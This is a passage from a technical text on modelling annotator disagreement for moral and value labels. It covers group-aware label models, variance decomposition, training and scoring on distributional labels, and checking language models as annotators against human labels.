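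Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated annotators and 500 items, with five labels per item. A fifth of the annotators belonged to a minority group. They varied the share of items on which the groups truly disagreed, from none to all, and the average rate of random answers, from 0 to 25%. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and two similar methods still recovered the majority's labels but got more of the minority's wrong. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

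The simulated annotators matched NUTMEG's assumptions, with one true label per group and random answers from everyone else. The results show that the method works when those assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real annotators.

A second simulation varied the size of the minority. With five labels per item, NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy on the minority's labels when the minority made up 30% of the annotators. At 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy. Much of the difference arises because random assignment leaves some items with no minority annotator. This happens on about one item in six with five annotators and a 30% minority, and still on about one in five with 15 annotators and a 10% minority. Assigning some minority annotators to every item would be much cheaper than buying more labels from randomly assigned annotators.

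On real data the results were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from people whose gender, age, race and education they knew, and trained classifiers to predict the distribution of each group's labels. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority labels, MACE's labels or the raw answers. For offensiveness, the choice of labels made no significant difference. They took this as a sign that offensiveness ratings didn't vary systematically between these groups. When they read the examples, they found most were highly subjective. For instance, some people of any age or gender might consider an encouraging remark offensive because it contains vulgar language.

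NUTMEG's group truths protect only minorities that the team has named in advance. The model still treats a minority within a group as careless. Suppose people in each group sincerely disagree with their own group's usual answer on 40% of posts. If guesses split evenly between two labels, the competence that fits this rate is 0.2, so the model treats them as guessing on 80% of posts. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real data varies more within groups than their model allows.

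### Checking whether the grouping matters

NUTMEG assumes that the grouping matters and doesn't test whether it does. If a team grouped its annotators by whether they were born on an odd or even date, the model would still estimate separate true labels for each group. If three people from one group and two from the other label each post, all with the same view and each paying attention with probability 0.8, the two groups' most probable labels will differ on about 12% of posts by chance (with ties broken at random). In the simulations, NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when real disagreement was rare.

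A team can check a grouping by shuffling it. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compare agreement within a group with agreement between its members and everyone else:

$$\text{group association index} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with outsiders}}$$

An index value of 1 means that group members agree with one another no more than they agree with outsiders. To test whether a higher value could be due to chance, the researchers randomly reassign the annotators' demographic profiles, recalculate the index, and repeat this many times. They keep each person's labels together because 40 labels from one person are not 40 independent pieces of evidence about a group. If only a few shuffled groups have an index as high as the real one, the higher agreement within the real group is probably not due to chance.

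The five annotators of the dog post are too few for this test. There are only ten ways to choose which two of them form group B, so on average one shuffle in ten reproduces the real grouping. That holds even if the same three people disagree with the same two on a hundred posts. Showing that the groups differ requires more annotators, because more posts would only show that these five people differ consistently.

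Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the test to the safety data from *Balancing Quality and Variation*, with the spammers removed. This left 104 people in the United States who had all judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. Neither age nor gender alone showed a significant pattern. Latino and Latina raters had an index of 1.14, and white men had the highest at 1.26, partly because they strongly preferred "safe" to "unsafe". Asian women had an index of 0.54, meaning they agreed with outsiders more than with one another, so a single ground truth for the group would describe them poorly.

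These results are weaker than they look. There were only nine white men and nine Asian women, and the researchers tested many groups. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the white men's index remained significant. Their significance test is also lenient, because it counts only the shuffles on whichever side the real value falls. At a threshold of 0.05, about one in ten groups with no real difference would appear significant before the correction.

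A team should choose its groups before looking at the labels. Ivey and colleagues suggest that researchers without background information on annotators could instead group people who label alike. Members of such groups agree with each other because they were grouped that way, so the groups would nearly always pass the ordinary shuffle test. The team would have to form the groups on one set of posts and test them on another.

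### Splitting the variation among several sources

A multilevel model doesn't have to assign all disagreement to either carelessness or groups. It estimates how much of the variation in labels comes from each of several sources. For ratings on a scale, one version is

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + u_i + a_j + g_k + v_{ik} + d_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here annotator $j$ from group $k$ rates item $i$ for the $t$-th time, and $\mu$ is the overall average. For yes/no labels, the same terms usually add up to the log-odds of a "yes".

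| Term | Meaning for a loyalty label | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| $u_i$: item | Most people see more loyalty in this post than in others | Several people per post |
| $a_j$: person | Somebody finds loyalty everywhere | Many posts per person |
| $g_k$: group | One group finds more loyalty overall | Many people per group |
| $v_{ik}$: group and item | One group sees more loyalty in this post in particular | Several people from each group on the same post |
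| $d_{ij}$: person and item | Somebody has a personal but stable reading of this post | Repeated labels from the same person |
| $e_{ijt}$: residual | Somebody slips on this occasion | Repeated labels from the same person |

NUTMEG combines $u_i$, $g_k$ and $v_{ik}$ in its group truths and treats everything else as guessing. The multilevel model can instead show that group differences are real but small compared with differences between individuals.

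Only repeated labels can separate a stable personal reading from a slip. Everything except the slip is the same both times, so subtracting one rating from the other leaves only the difference between two slips. If slips are independent, their variance is half the average squared difference:

$$\sigma_e^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{(y_{ij1}-y_{ij2})^2}$$

Suppose the item, person and group terms leave a variance of 1.0 unexplained in a single round of ratings on a five-point loyalty scale. If the squared difference between people's first and second ratings averages 0.6, slips account for half of that, or 0.3, of the variance, and stable personal readings account for the remaining 0.7. A team with only one round might have dismissed the whole 1.0 as noise. The calculation assumes that people neither remember their first answers nor change their minds between rounds.

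Slips are common enough to matter. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of models of annotator disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. The invented annotators in the dog post example, who are attentive with probability 0.8, would contradict themselves on 18% of yes/no items if they answered each one twice.

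Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, tried to separate these sources with real labels. Four people had judged whether one sentence follows from another for 500 pairs of sentences, and had explained their answers in writing. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, differences between items were the largest source of variation (a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds, against 0.30 for annotators). When they counted only labels that were later rejected by the same person who gave them, differences between annotators were larger (1.19, against 0.05 for items). As with the dog post, which source looked most important depended on the definition of an error.

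Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people, partly because certain pairs of annotators accepted each other's labels more often than expected from how strict each was in general. But in four of the 16 pairings, people were judging their own work, so some of this pattern may only show that people find their own explanations convincing. With only four annotators, estimates of how much they vary are also very uncertain. The researchers also warn that shared rules of thumb or training could produce the same pattern.

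The split of variance also differs greatly between tasks. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) found that, in scores for correctness, differences between questions accounted for 34% of the variance and differences between annotators for only 1%. The remaining 65% was unexplained, and it includes any stable differences in how individual annotators read particular items.

Researchers also have to decide whether they want to explain variation in the labels or variation in how much annotators disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) looked at doctors' verdicts on whether language models' answers to health questions met set criteria. The criterion a doctor applied explained 15.8% of the variation in the verdicts, but only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. Some criteria were harder to meet but not much more divisive.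 Similarly, researchers labelling posts for loyalty could find large differences between posts and still know little about which posts divide their annotators.

### Which groupings explain disagreement

Teams usually group annotators by age, gender or race because platforms already have this information. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B see loyalty in the dog post, the groups differ, but guessing a person's answer from their group will still be wrong 40% of the time.

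Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether such groups help to predict individual annotators' labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States. One model learned only from each person's own labels. A second also received the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third received a shuffled version of this information. Using the real groups never significantly improved predictions over using no groups or shuffled ones. For women, for example, the average scores on a 100-point measure were 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled ones.

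This is good evidence that demographics add little once a model has about 20 labels from a person. The groups may still differ in their average views, and demographics may still help when the model has no labels from an annotator. The dataset covered toxicity in general, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect groups to matter more when the comments are about those groups. For a loyalty label, an annotator's religion might matter for posts about leaving a church but hardly at all for posts about football.

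Grouping annotators by their own moral values might be more useful for moral labels. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight world regions each to rate the offensiveness of 40 social media comments. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments in the full set. They also answered 36 questions about how much they cared about the six foundations in the revised moral foundations theory, so researchers can compare people by their values as well as by where they live.

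*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), by the same researchers, analyses the ratings. Average ratings were lowest, at 0.80, in Oceania and in the region covering China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, and highest, at 1.19, in the Arab countries. Giving half the participants a definition of extreme offensiveness reduced the regional differences but didn't remove them. In a multilevel model, however, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. People who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points. The country averages for care and purity had no significant effect. Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values matter far more than region in how people judge offensiveness.

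There is strong evidence that individuals within a region differ far more than the regions do, but much weaker evidence that moral values explain the differences between individuals. The 39.5% covers everything that makes one person's ratings higher than another's, including a habit of using the top of the scale. Even if people's care scores had a standard deviation of one point, an effect of 0.14 would account for only about 1% of the variance in ratings, which is similar to the share for regions. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was larger (0.27) than the effect of individual deviations. It wasn't significant ($p = 0.087$), but such an effect is hard to detect with only 21 countries.

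Some of the regional difference could also be annotator error. To catch careless participants, the researchers included five plainly inoffensive comments and removed everyone who failed this check, but someone who clicked "not offensive at all" 40 times would have passed. Participants in China gave unusually low ratings, which may reflect local norms, participants' age or inattention. Including a few plainly offensive comments would have helped rule out inattention. Better attention checks can't show whether "offensive" means the same thing in each country.

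*D3CODE* also compared the two groupings on the group association index, and region did better. The researchers sorted participants into six clusters by similarity of moral values. The cluster whose members cared little about purity had the highest index of any group (1.46), but four other clusters were close to 1 and the last was 0.75. North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa, three of the eight regions, had an index significantly above 1 after correction for the number of tests. But chance-corrected agreement within these regions was only about 0.14, so a single "North American" label for a comment would still misrepresent many North Americans.

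## Training and scoring models on labels that keep disagreement

If a single "North American" label misrepresents many North Americans, a team can train a classifier on each annotator's own labels, called disaggregated labels, instead of merging them. Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between annotators can carry information and is worth keeping. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, which collects and analyses the separate labels, from a strong form, which also trains or tests models on them.

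### Four ways to use separate labels

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the distribution | The text | The share of annotators expected to choose each label | Several labels per text, but no record of who gave them |
| An output layer per annotator | The text and the annotator's ID | That annotator's label | Many labels from each annotator |
| Annotator embeddings | The text, the ID and sometimes demographics | That annotator's label | Many annotators, who may each have labelled little |
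| Calibration answers | The text and a person's answers to a few set questions | That person's label | A large group who answered the same questions |

The first method replaces the majority label with the annotators' split. If six of ten people tag the dog post as loyalty, the model's target is 60% "yes". Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the annotators' shares $h_k$ and the predicted shares $p_k$:

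$$\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,p)=\sum_k h_k\log\frac{h_k}{p_k}$$

A team can also draw one of the annotators' labels at random for each text on each pass through the data. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that this has the same training objective on average, with more random variation at each step. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the case for either method by arguing that a model trained on majority labels becomes overconfident about texts that divide people.

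Moral datasets often have only three to five labels per text, which is few for measuring disagreement. If a population splits 60/40 over a post, four randomly chosen people will be unanimous 16% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how many annotators a model needs, using 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 labels for whether one sentence follows from the other. About ten annotators per item were enough for most of the improvement in the predicted shares, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. A dataset with more texts might need fewer annotators for each. Nobody has run this experiment on value labels.

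Kohli also tried label smoothing, an alternative that needs no extra annotation. It makes the model slightly less certain about every item by the same amount, but it didn't help the model recognise disputed items. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement was at most 0.49 with smoothing, about the same as with majority labels, but 0.64 when the model was trained on the actual share of annotators who chose each label.

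The second method gives each annotator a small set of weights on top of a shared language model. The third describes each annotator by a short list of numbers, an embedding, which the model learns along with everything else. Xu and Jurgens write the prediction for text $i$ and annotator $j$ as

$$p(y_{ij}\mid h_i,e_j)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\phi(h_i,e_j)\big)$$

Here $h_i$ represents the text, $e_j$ is the annotator's embedding, and $\phi$ is a learned function that combines them. Annotators with similar labels can get similar embeddings, so the model can handle thousands of people who each labelled only a few texts.

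Embeddings can include demographics too. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that sends each text and annotator to two or three of several specialised subnetworks, depending partly on the annotator's demographics. On 107,620 comments rated for toxicity by 17,172 people, it had a lower error in every demographic group than all the models it was compared with. It did worse on chatbot safety ratings, where demographics predicted little. Only 40% of the annotators in the toxicity data appeared in both training and test sets, compared with at least 85% in the other four datasets, so demographics may have helped because the model had no earlier labels from most of the people it was tested on. But the compared models also differed in design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of demographics.

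The fourth method suits people who weren't among the original annotators. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put about ten of a person's earlier labels into a language model's prompt and had the model predict that person's next label. Combining these individual predictions also gave competitive estimates of the label distribution.

### Predicting how one person reads a post

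To study Schwartz values, Epstein and colleagues gathered posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans. They had 1,079 people rate 30 posts each, which produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. Raters scored each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values, after completing a short training and passing a test on four posts.

To compare two people, the researchers ranked the 19 values by each person's scores for a post and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was only 0.201. This measure can exaggerate small disagreements, because most scores are zero and a small change to one can move a value past many others. It also leaves out raters who gave a post zero on every value, even when both raters did so.

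| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on the consensus for 600 posts | 0.294 |
| The personalised model | 0.334 |

The personalised model starts from the scores from the trained GPT-4o and adjusts them using the person's answers to 25 calibration questions, such as how much a particular post reflects caring. To choose the questions, Epstein and colleagues had 51 other people rate the same 30 posts and looked for patterns in their disagreements. It took 25 patterns to account for 86% of the variation, so these people did not fall into a few clear groups.

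People agreed with the personalised predictions more than with one another, but a model can achieve that without knowing anything about individuals, because a prediction of the shared reading leaves out the slips and quirks in any one person's ratings. If people's differences from the shared reading are independent, a perfect estimate of it would correlate with each person at about $\sqrt{0.201} = 0.45$. The consensus model reached 0.294. Personalisation added only 0.04, and part of that may come from the second round of training. A version with the calibration answers shuffled between people would show how much, but none of the five comparisons includes this control.

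The remaining gain could reflect real differences in how people read posts or only their labelling habits. Ranking the values within a post removes the effect of a habit of scoring everything high, but not of a habit of seeing care in every post. Personalisation changed the scores for humility more than those for any other value, by 0.77 points on average, although none of the 25 questions is about humility. The model must have inferred how people would rate humility from their answers about other values, so the change may reflect their general labelling habits more than how they understand humility.

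Other evidence points to real differences in interpretation. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held a value predicted whether they saw it in posts. Some raters also explained their scores. In a post about an American football player thanking a fourth-grade teacher, one saw gratitude to those who inspire us and another saw a story about success. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often raters disagree for such reasons.

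The study therefore supports a label such as "this reader sees achievement here" better than one such as "this post expresses achievement". If a codebook defines achievement, seeing it in a post because one values it would be a bias. Even for the first label, predicting a person's later labels from their earlier ones mainly shows that the person is consistent, since someone who always mistakes politeness for humility would also be easy to predict.

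### Annotator layers for moral foundations

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren and colleagues compared annotators' personal readings of tweets with their labelling habits more directly. They trained a separate classifier for each foundation on the Twitter corpus to label tweets "virtue", "vice" or "absent". Their simple version adds three numbers per annotator, one for each label, to the shared model's scores. If an annotator often chooses "absent", the model raises its "absent" score for that annotator on every tweet. The fuller version gives each annotator 771 numbers, so the adjustment can depend on what the tweet says.

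They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's tags that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. F1 for individual annotators' labels, averaged over the three labels and five foundations, was 62.6 without annotator information, 66.8 with the simple layer and 72.8 with the fuller one. The gains below leave out "absent", which all three models predicted well.

| Foundation | Gain in F1 from the fuller layer, virtue and vice averaged |
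|---|---|
| Authority | 19.9 |
| Purity | 19.3 |
| Loyalty | 11.4 |
| Care | 10.4 |
| Fairness | 6.8 |

The three largest gains are for the "binding" foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. Ren and colleagues suggest that readers differ more over these because fewer people endorse them. The gains don't clearly separate these foundations from the others, because loyalty gained only one point more than care. Label rarity doesn't explain the pattern, since annotators used loyalty and authority about equally often. Authority and purity started with the lowest scores, so they had more room to improve.

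The simple layer mostly captures annotators' labelling habits. When Ren and colleagues replaced its learned numbers with a count of how often each annotator used each label relative to the others, the model did about as well. The habits do at least vary by moral foundation. Two annotators who both favoured "vice" on care leaned in opposite directions on fairness.

The fuller layer captures more than that, but may not capture a stable moral outlook. To get one label per tweet, the researchers had the model predict the answers of all 23 annotators and averaged them. With the fuller layer, these averages matched the aggregated labels considerably worse than an ordinary classifier's predictions did. The researchers attribute this to tweets on topics that many annotators had never labelled. We would expect a layer that had learned how somebody thinks about loyalty in general to transfer better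 between topics.

### Scoring without a single right answer

Ordinary accuracy counts how often a model picks the majority label. Researchers need other measures to tell whether it predicts the split. Cross-entropy is the most common in training:

$$\mathrm{CE}(h,p)=-\sum_k h_k\log p_k$$

It equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the human answers, which is highest when people are evenly divided. Even a perfect prediction therefore has a cross-entropy above zero on a disputed post, and scores from datasets with different amounts of disagreement aren't comparable. A single confident mistake can also dominate the average. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids these problems by comparing both distributions with their midpoint $m$:

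$$\mathrm{JSD}(h,p)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(h+p)$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, never exceeds 1.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for models that learn from disagreement. The organisers dropped cross-entropy and, for unordered categories, summed the absolute differences between the predicted and actual share of answers in each category. For graded labels, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the actual ones. Predicting "strongly supports the value" when people answered "supports" therefore gives a smaller error than predicting "strongly violates".

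Two further measures are per-annotator accuracy, which compares predictions with each person's own labels, and worst-group error, which is the error for the group where the model has the highest error. Worst-group error is unreliable when groups are very small, because the highest of many noisy estimates is often the highest only by chance.

In an invented example, six annotators from group A and four from group B answer whether four posts express loyalty. As before, they split six to four over the dog post, with group A saying yes and group B saying no.

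| Post | Group A: yes | Group B: yes | Share of yes | Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fan's vow to a team | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| The dog post | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 60% | 95% | 45% |
| Reporting a friend's theft | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 40% | 5% | 45% |
| A recipe | 0 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 10% | 5% | 10% |

A prediction above 50% counts as a "yes" for the measures that need a single label.

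| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 100% | 75% |
| Per-annotator accuracy | 75% | 70% |
| Cross-entropy (the best possible is 0.72) | 1.14 | 0.74 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.074 | 0.005 |
| Worst-group error | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Model 1 picks the majority label on every post but predicts near-unanimous agreement on the two disputed posts. Model 2 gets the majority wrong on the dog post, but its predicted shares are much closer to people's actual answers. Model 2's lower worst-group error is partly luck, because its one mistake matched group B's label. A model with a separate output for each group could have predicted both groups' labels.

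Similar trade-offs appear with real value labels. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, trained the language model RoBERTa either on majority labels or on the share of annotators who chose each label. They used the Twitter and Reddit moral foundations corpora and ValueEval, a set of about 9,000 arguments labelled with values. In each cell below, the first figure is for training on majority labels and the second is for training on shares.

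| Measure | ValueEval | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) | 0.165 / 0.142 | 0.122 / 0.124 | 0.139 / 0.153 |
| Correlation of model uncertainty with human disagreement | 0.155 / 0.253 | 0.291 / 0.407 | 0.505 / 0.535 |
| F1 against the majority label | 0.639 / 0.634 | 0.730 / 0.712 | 0.828 / 0.821 |
| F1 for the worst-served fifth of annotators | 0.519 / 0.526 | 0.665 / 0.620 | 0.540 / 0.547 |

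Falk and Lapesa consider training on shares the best approach overall. It was consistently better at recognising which texts divide people. On the other measures its advantage was small or missing, and on Reddit it did worse for the worst-served annotators. There the model was often too uncertain about texts people agreed on. The majority-trained system was also a strong baseline because it averaged five separately trained models, which made its predictions less extreme.

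It is hard to predict individual annotators' labels well enough to find disputed texts. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) used the ValueEval labels of four annotators for eight values. One approach predicted each annotator's labels and marked a text as subjective wherever the predictions differed. Its best F1 was 0.36, below the 0.51 for random guessing. A model trained directly to recognise disputed texts reached 0.70, and a larger one 0.80. The gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers balanced the training data for the direct approach but couldn't do so for the other. The random guesser's precision of 0.53 also suggests that about half of its test items were disputed, so the two approaches may not have been tested on the same mix of disputed and undisputed items. Still, someone who only needs to know where to collect more labels has little reason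 to model each annotator first.

### Errors, missing people and single decisions

A model trained on every label also learns from the careless ones. Suppose a fifth of the answers are random guesses, split evenly between yes and no. A post that everybody would tag as loyalty on careful reading will then get only 90% "yes" on average, and a perfectly trained model will reproduce the 10% "no" that came from guessing. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that noise can be mistaken for subjectivity in their data. They count a text as disputed if even one of the four annotators differs. If each annotator mislabels 5% of the texts, 19% of the texts on which all four really agree will look disputed.

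Defenders of perspectivism can reply, as Ren and colleagues argue, that random slips are unpredictable, so a model that predicts an annotator's new labels better than a shared model does has found something stable. This argument rules out pure carelessness but not consistent mistakes, such as taking loyalty to mean any kept promise. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that better texts or instructions would resolve from disagreement rooted in who the annotators are. Only the second kind is a good training target, so a team should fix its manual and have some annotators label the same texts twice before it trains on the disagreement.

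The annotators may also be too few or too unusual for their disagreements to reflect those of a wider population. The Reddit corpus has only five annotators, so even a model that reproduces their disagreements perfectly doesn't show how Reddit users disagree. Epstein and colleagues had a far larger and politically balanced sample, but a typical post had only six raters, all of them American. Keeping every annotator's label, not just the majority label, lets later users reweight groups, as *Jury Learning* does, but reweighting can't recover the views of people who weren't surveyed.

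The third, practical objection is that a moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, which requires a single decision rather than a distribution. A model can even get worse at giving one answer as it gets better at predicting individuals, as happened with the fuller annotator layer. But individual predictions can be combined without averaging them. Álvarez and Araque (2024), in *Moral Disagreement over Serious Matters*, trained one model per annotator on the Twitter corpus, then trained another model to predict the majority label from those models' predictions. This did much better than training on the text alone.

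A team that only needs the majority label may do just as well with an ordinary classifier, which takes fewer resources. Separate predictions are more useful when people disagree about the rule for deciding. If the care home company had a model that predicted each community's answers, it could start by tagging posts that a majority in either community objects to and later switch to tagging only those that majorities in both object to, without collecting new labels or retraining.

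## Using language models as annotators and checking their labels

Training a classifier on annotators' separate labels takes thousands of labelled posts. A general language model needs only a prompt that describes the label, so a team can quickly tag a whole collection. But someone still has to check whether the tags match the codebook's definitions, and check again whenever the prompt or model changes.

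### The procedure in order

Suppose a team wants to know what share of 50,000 Reddit comments express loyalty.

1. Fix the codebook and the prompt. The prompt should contain the codebook's definition and its rulings on borderline cases, such as whether a promise to one grandfather counts. The team tries out wordings on practice comments, then records the final prompt, model version and settings.
2. Label a random sample by hand. At least three people label a few hundred comments from the whole collection without seeing the model's answers. If they only checked comments the model had tagged, they would find its false alarms but none of its misses.
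3. Compare the model with the human labels, one label at a time. The team reports the share of true cases that the model misses, the share of other comments that it wrongly tags, and how well the annotators agree with one another.
4. Read the errors, sorted by topic and by group. The model may recognise loyalty to a country but miss loyalty to a friend, or match one group's readings better than another's.
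5. Correct the final estimates for the model's error rates.
6. Repeat the comparison when the model or prompt changes. The same human labels will do, unless the kind of text has changed too.

Even with a detailed prompt, a model's labels still need to be compared with human labels. In the Moralization Corpus experiment, the models found far more moralizations than experts who had the same instructions.

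When a label is rare, people have to label many comments to find enough examples of it. If 10% of comments express loyalty, a random sample of 300 will contain about 30 that do. If the model misses nine of those, its estimated miss rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. The team can add more comments that the model tagged as expressing loyalty, as long as it weights them down to their share of the collection.

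### Opposite verdicts on moral foundations

In 2025, the same two researchers published two studies with conflicting findings on how well language models recognise moral foundations. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, on the Twitter and Reddit corpora.

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) judged the models favourably. They also tested DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and added a third corpus, of news passages labelled by 654 crowdworkers. They estimated the true labels with a version of Dawid and Skene's model, which allows for each annotator's habitual errors. On average, human annotators missed 52.7% of true cases and wrongly tagged 10.1% of other texts, while the models missed 19.4% and wrongly tagged 16.1%. The models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators.

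Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, counted a foundation as present if any annotator had tagged it. They compared five language models from Anthropic and OpenAI with DeBERTa, a much smaller model they had trained on the corpora, and concluded that language models miss much moral content. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 on Reddit comments differ sharply between the studies.

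| Foundation | Misses, modelled truth | Misses, any annotator | False alarms, modelled truth | False alarms, any annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | 31.6% | 15.2% | 19.2% |
| Fairness | 12.3% | 49.3% | 27.2% | 20.1% |
| Loyalty | 8.7% | 53.5% | 19.5% | 10.0% |
| Authority | 16.5% | 57.3% | 17.2% | 14.4% |
| Purity | 7.9% | 69.5% | 9.5% | 6.4% |

A calculation shows how much the rule for building the reference label can matter. Suppose 10% of comments truly express loyalty and three people label each comment. Each person finds 47.6% of the loyal comments and wrongly tags 5.4% of the others, the average human rates for loyalty on Reddit in *Beyond Human Judgment*. Assume the model's rates come from the same study and all errors are independent.

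| Reference label | Comments it counts as loyal | Model's misses | Model's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any annotator | 22% | 53% | 21% |
| Majority | 5% | 19% | 24% |
| The true label | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The model's tags are the same in every row. Its miss rate rises to 53% under the any-annotator rule because most of the comments that rule counts as loyal are one person's false alarms, which the model is unlikely to repeat. The calculation exaggerates the effect somewhat, since the any-annotator rule marked only about 11% of the real comments as loyal. A majority rule gives a result much closer to the true rate. Bulla and colleagues used a strict majority in another 2025 study and also judged language models favourably, but they had removed ambiguous texts.

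The modelled truth has a different problem. Skorski and Landowska fitted each language model as one more annotator, so its own labels affected the estimate of which answers were true. In the invented example, suppose one of the three people tags a comment as loyalty. Based on the human labels alone, the probability that the tag is correct is 23%. It rises to 58% if the model also tags the comment as loyalty, and drops to 3% if the model doesn't. On such comments, the reference matches the model's answer either way. Leaving the tested model out when estimating the truth would remove this advantage.

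The reference label can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because the model's tags differed too. The share of comments that a model tags must lie between its false alarm rate and the share of true cases it finds, so Claude Sonnet 4 must have tagged at least 19.5% of the Reddit comments as loyalty in *Beyond Human Judgment*. Its error rates and precision in *The Moral Gap* imply that it tagged only about 14% in that study. A more elaborate prompt raised this share to about 22%, close to the minimum for *Beyond Human Judgment*, and lowered the miss rate from 53.5% to 44.6%. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, the miss rate was only 8.7%. As a rough estimate, the prompt accounts for 9 of the 45 percentage points between the two studies' miss rates, and the reference label accounts for most of the rest.

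The comparison with DeBERTa also depends on the labels, because DeBERTa had learned the any-annotator rule from thousands of examples, while the language models had only a prompt. Averaged over the five foundations, F1 on Reddit was 0.58 for DeBERTa trained on Reddit comments, 0.49 for DeBERTa trained on tweets, and 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4. Training on tweets instead of Reddit comments therefore removed about three-quarters of DeBERTa's advantage over Claude. A team that already has thousands of labels from its own annotators should probably train a classifier on them, but a team that would have to use another project's labels has much less to gain.

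Skorski and Landowska argue that people overlook moral content that models find. They asked an independent expert to review posts where a model had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert sided with the model in most cases. Because the posts were chosen this way, the review can't show how often the model misses moral content that people see. In one example, a commenter urges someone to report a stolen cat to the police. No annotator found any moral content, but Claude Sonnet 4 tagged care, fairness and authority. A newer model wouldn't settle whether telling someone to call the police expresses authority, because that depends on how the codebook defines authority.

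### Testing whether a model may replace an annotator

A team can't judge from an F1 score of 0.46 alone whether to use the model, because an individual annotator might score no better. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares a model with each annotator directly. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

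It leaves out one annotator at a time and asks who agrees more with the others, the model or the person left out. Suppose two people tag the dog post as loyalty, a third doesn't, and the model does. When the test leaves out the third person, the model agrees with both of the others and that person with neither, so the model wins. When it leaves out one of the first two, the model and that person gave the same answer, so they tie. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which annotator $j$ does at least as well as the model. The model beats annotator $j$ if the data significantly support

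$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for testing several annotators, the model passes if it beats at least half of them. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompting method. None of the ten datasets had value labels.

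The basic test can be far too easy to pass when a label is rare. Suppose all three annotators tag loyalty on the same 4 of 100 posts, and each also tags two posts that nobody else does. A model that never tags loyalty does worse than each annotator on the four shared posts, better on the two that only that annotator tagged, and equally well on the other 94. It is only two percentage points behind each annotator, well within the allowance of ten, so it passes against all three. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, which a team testing a loyalty label should use.

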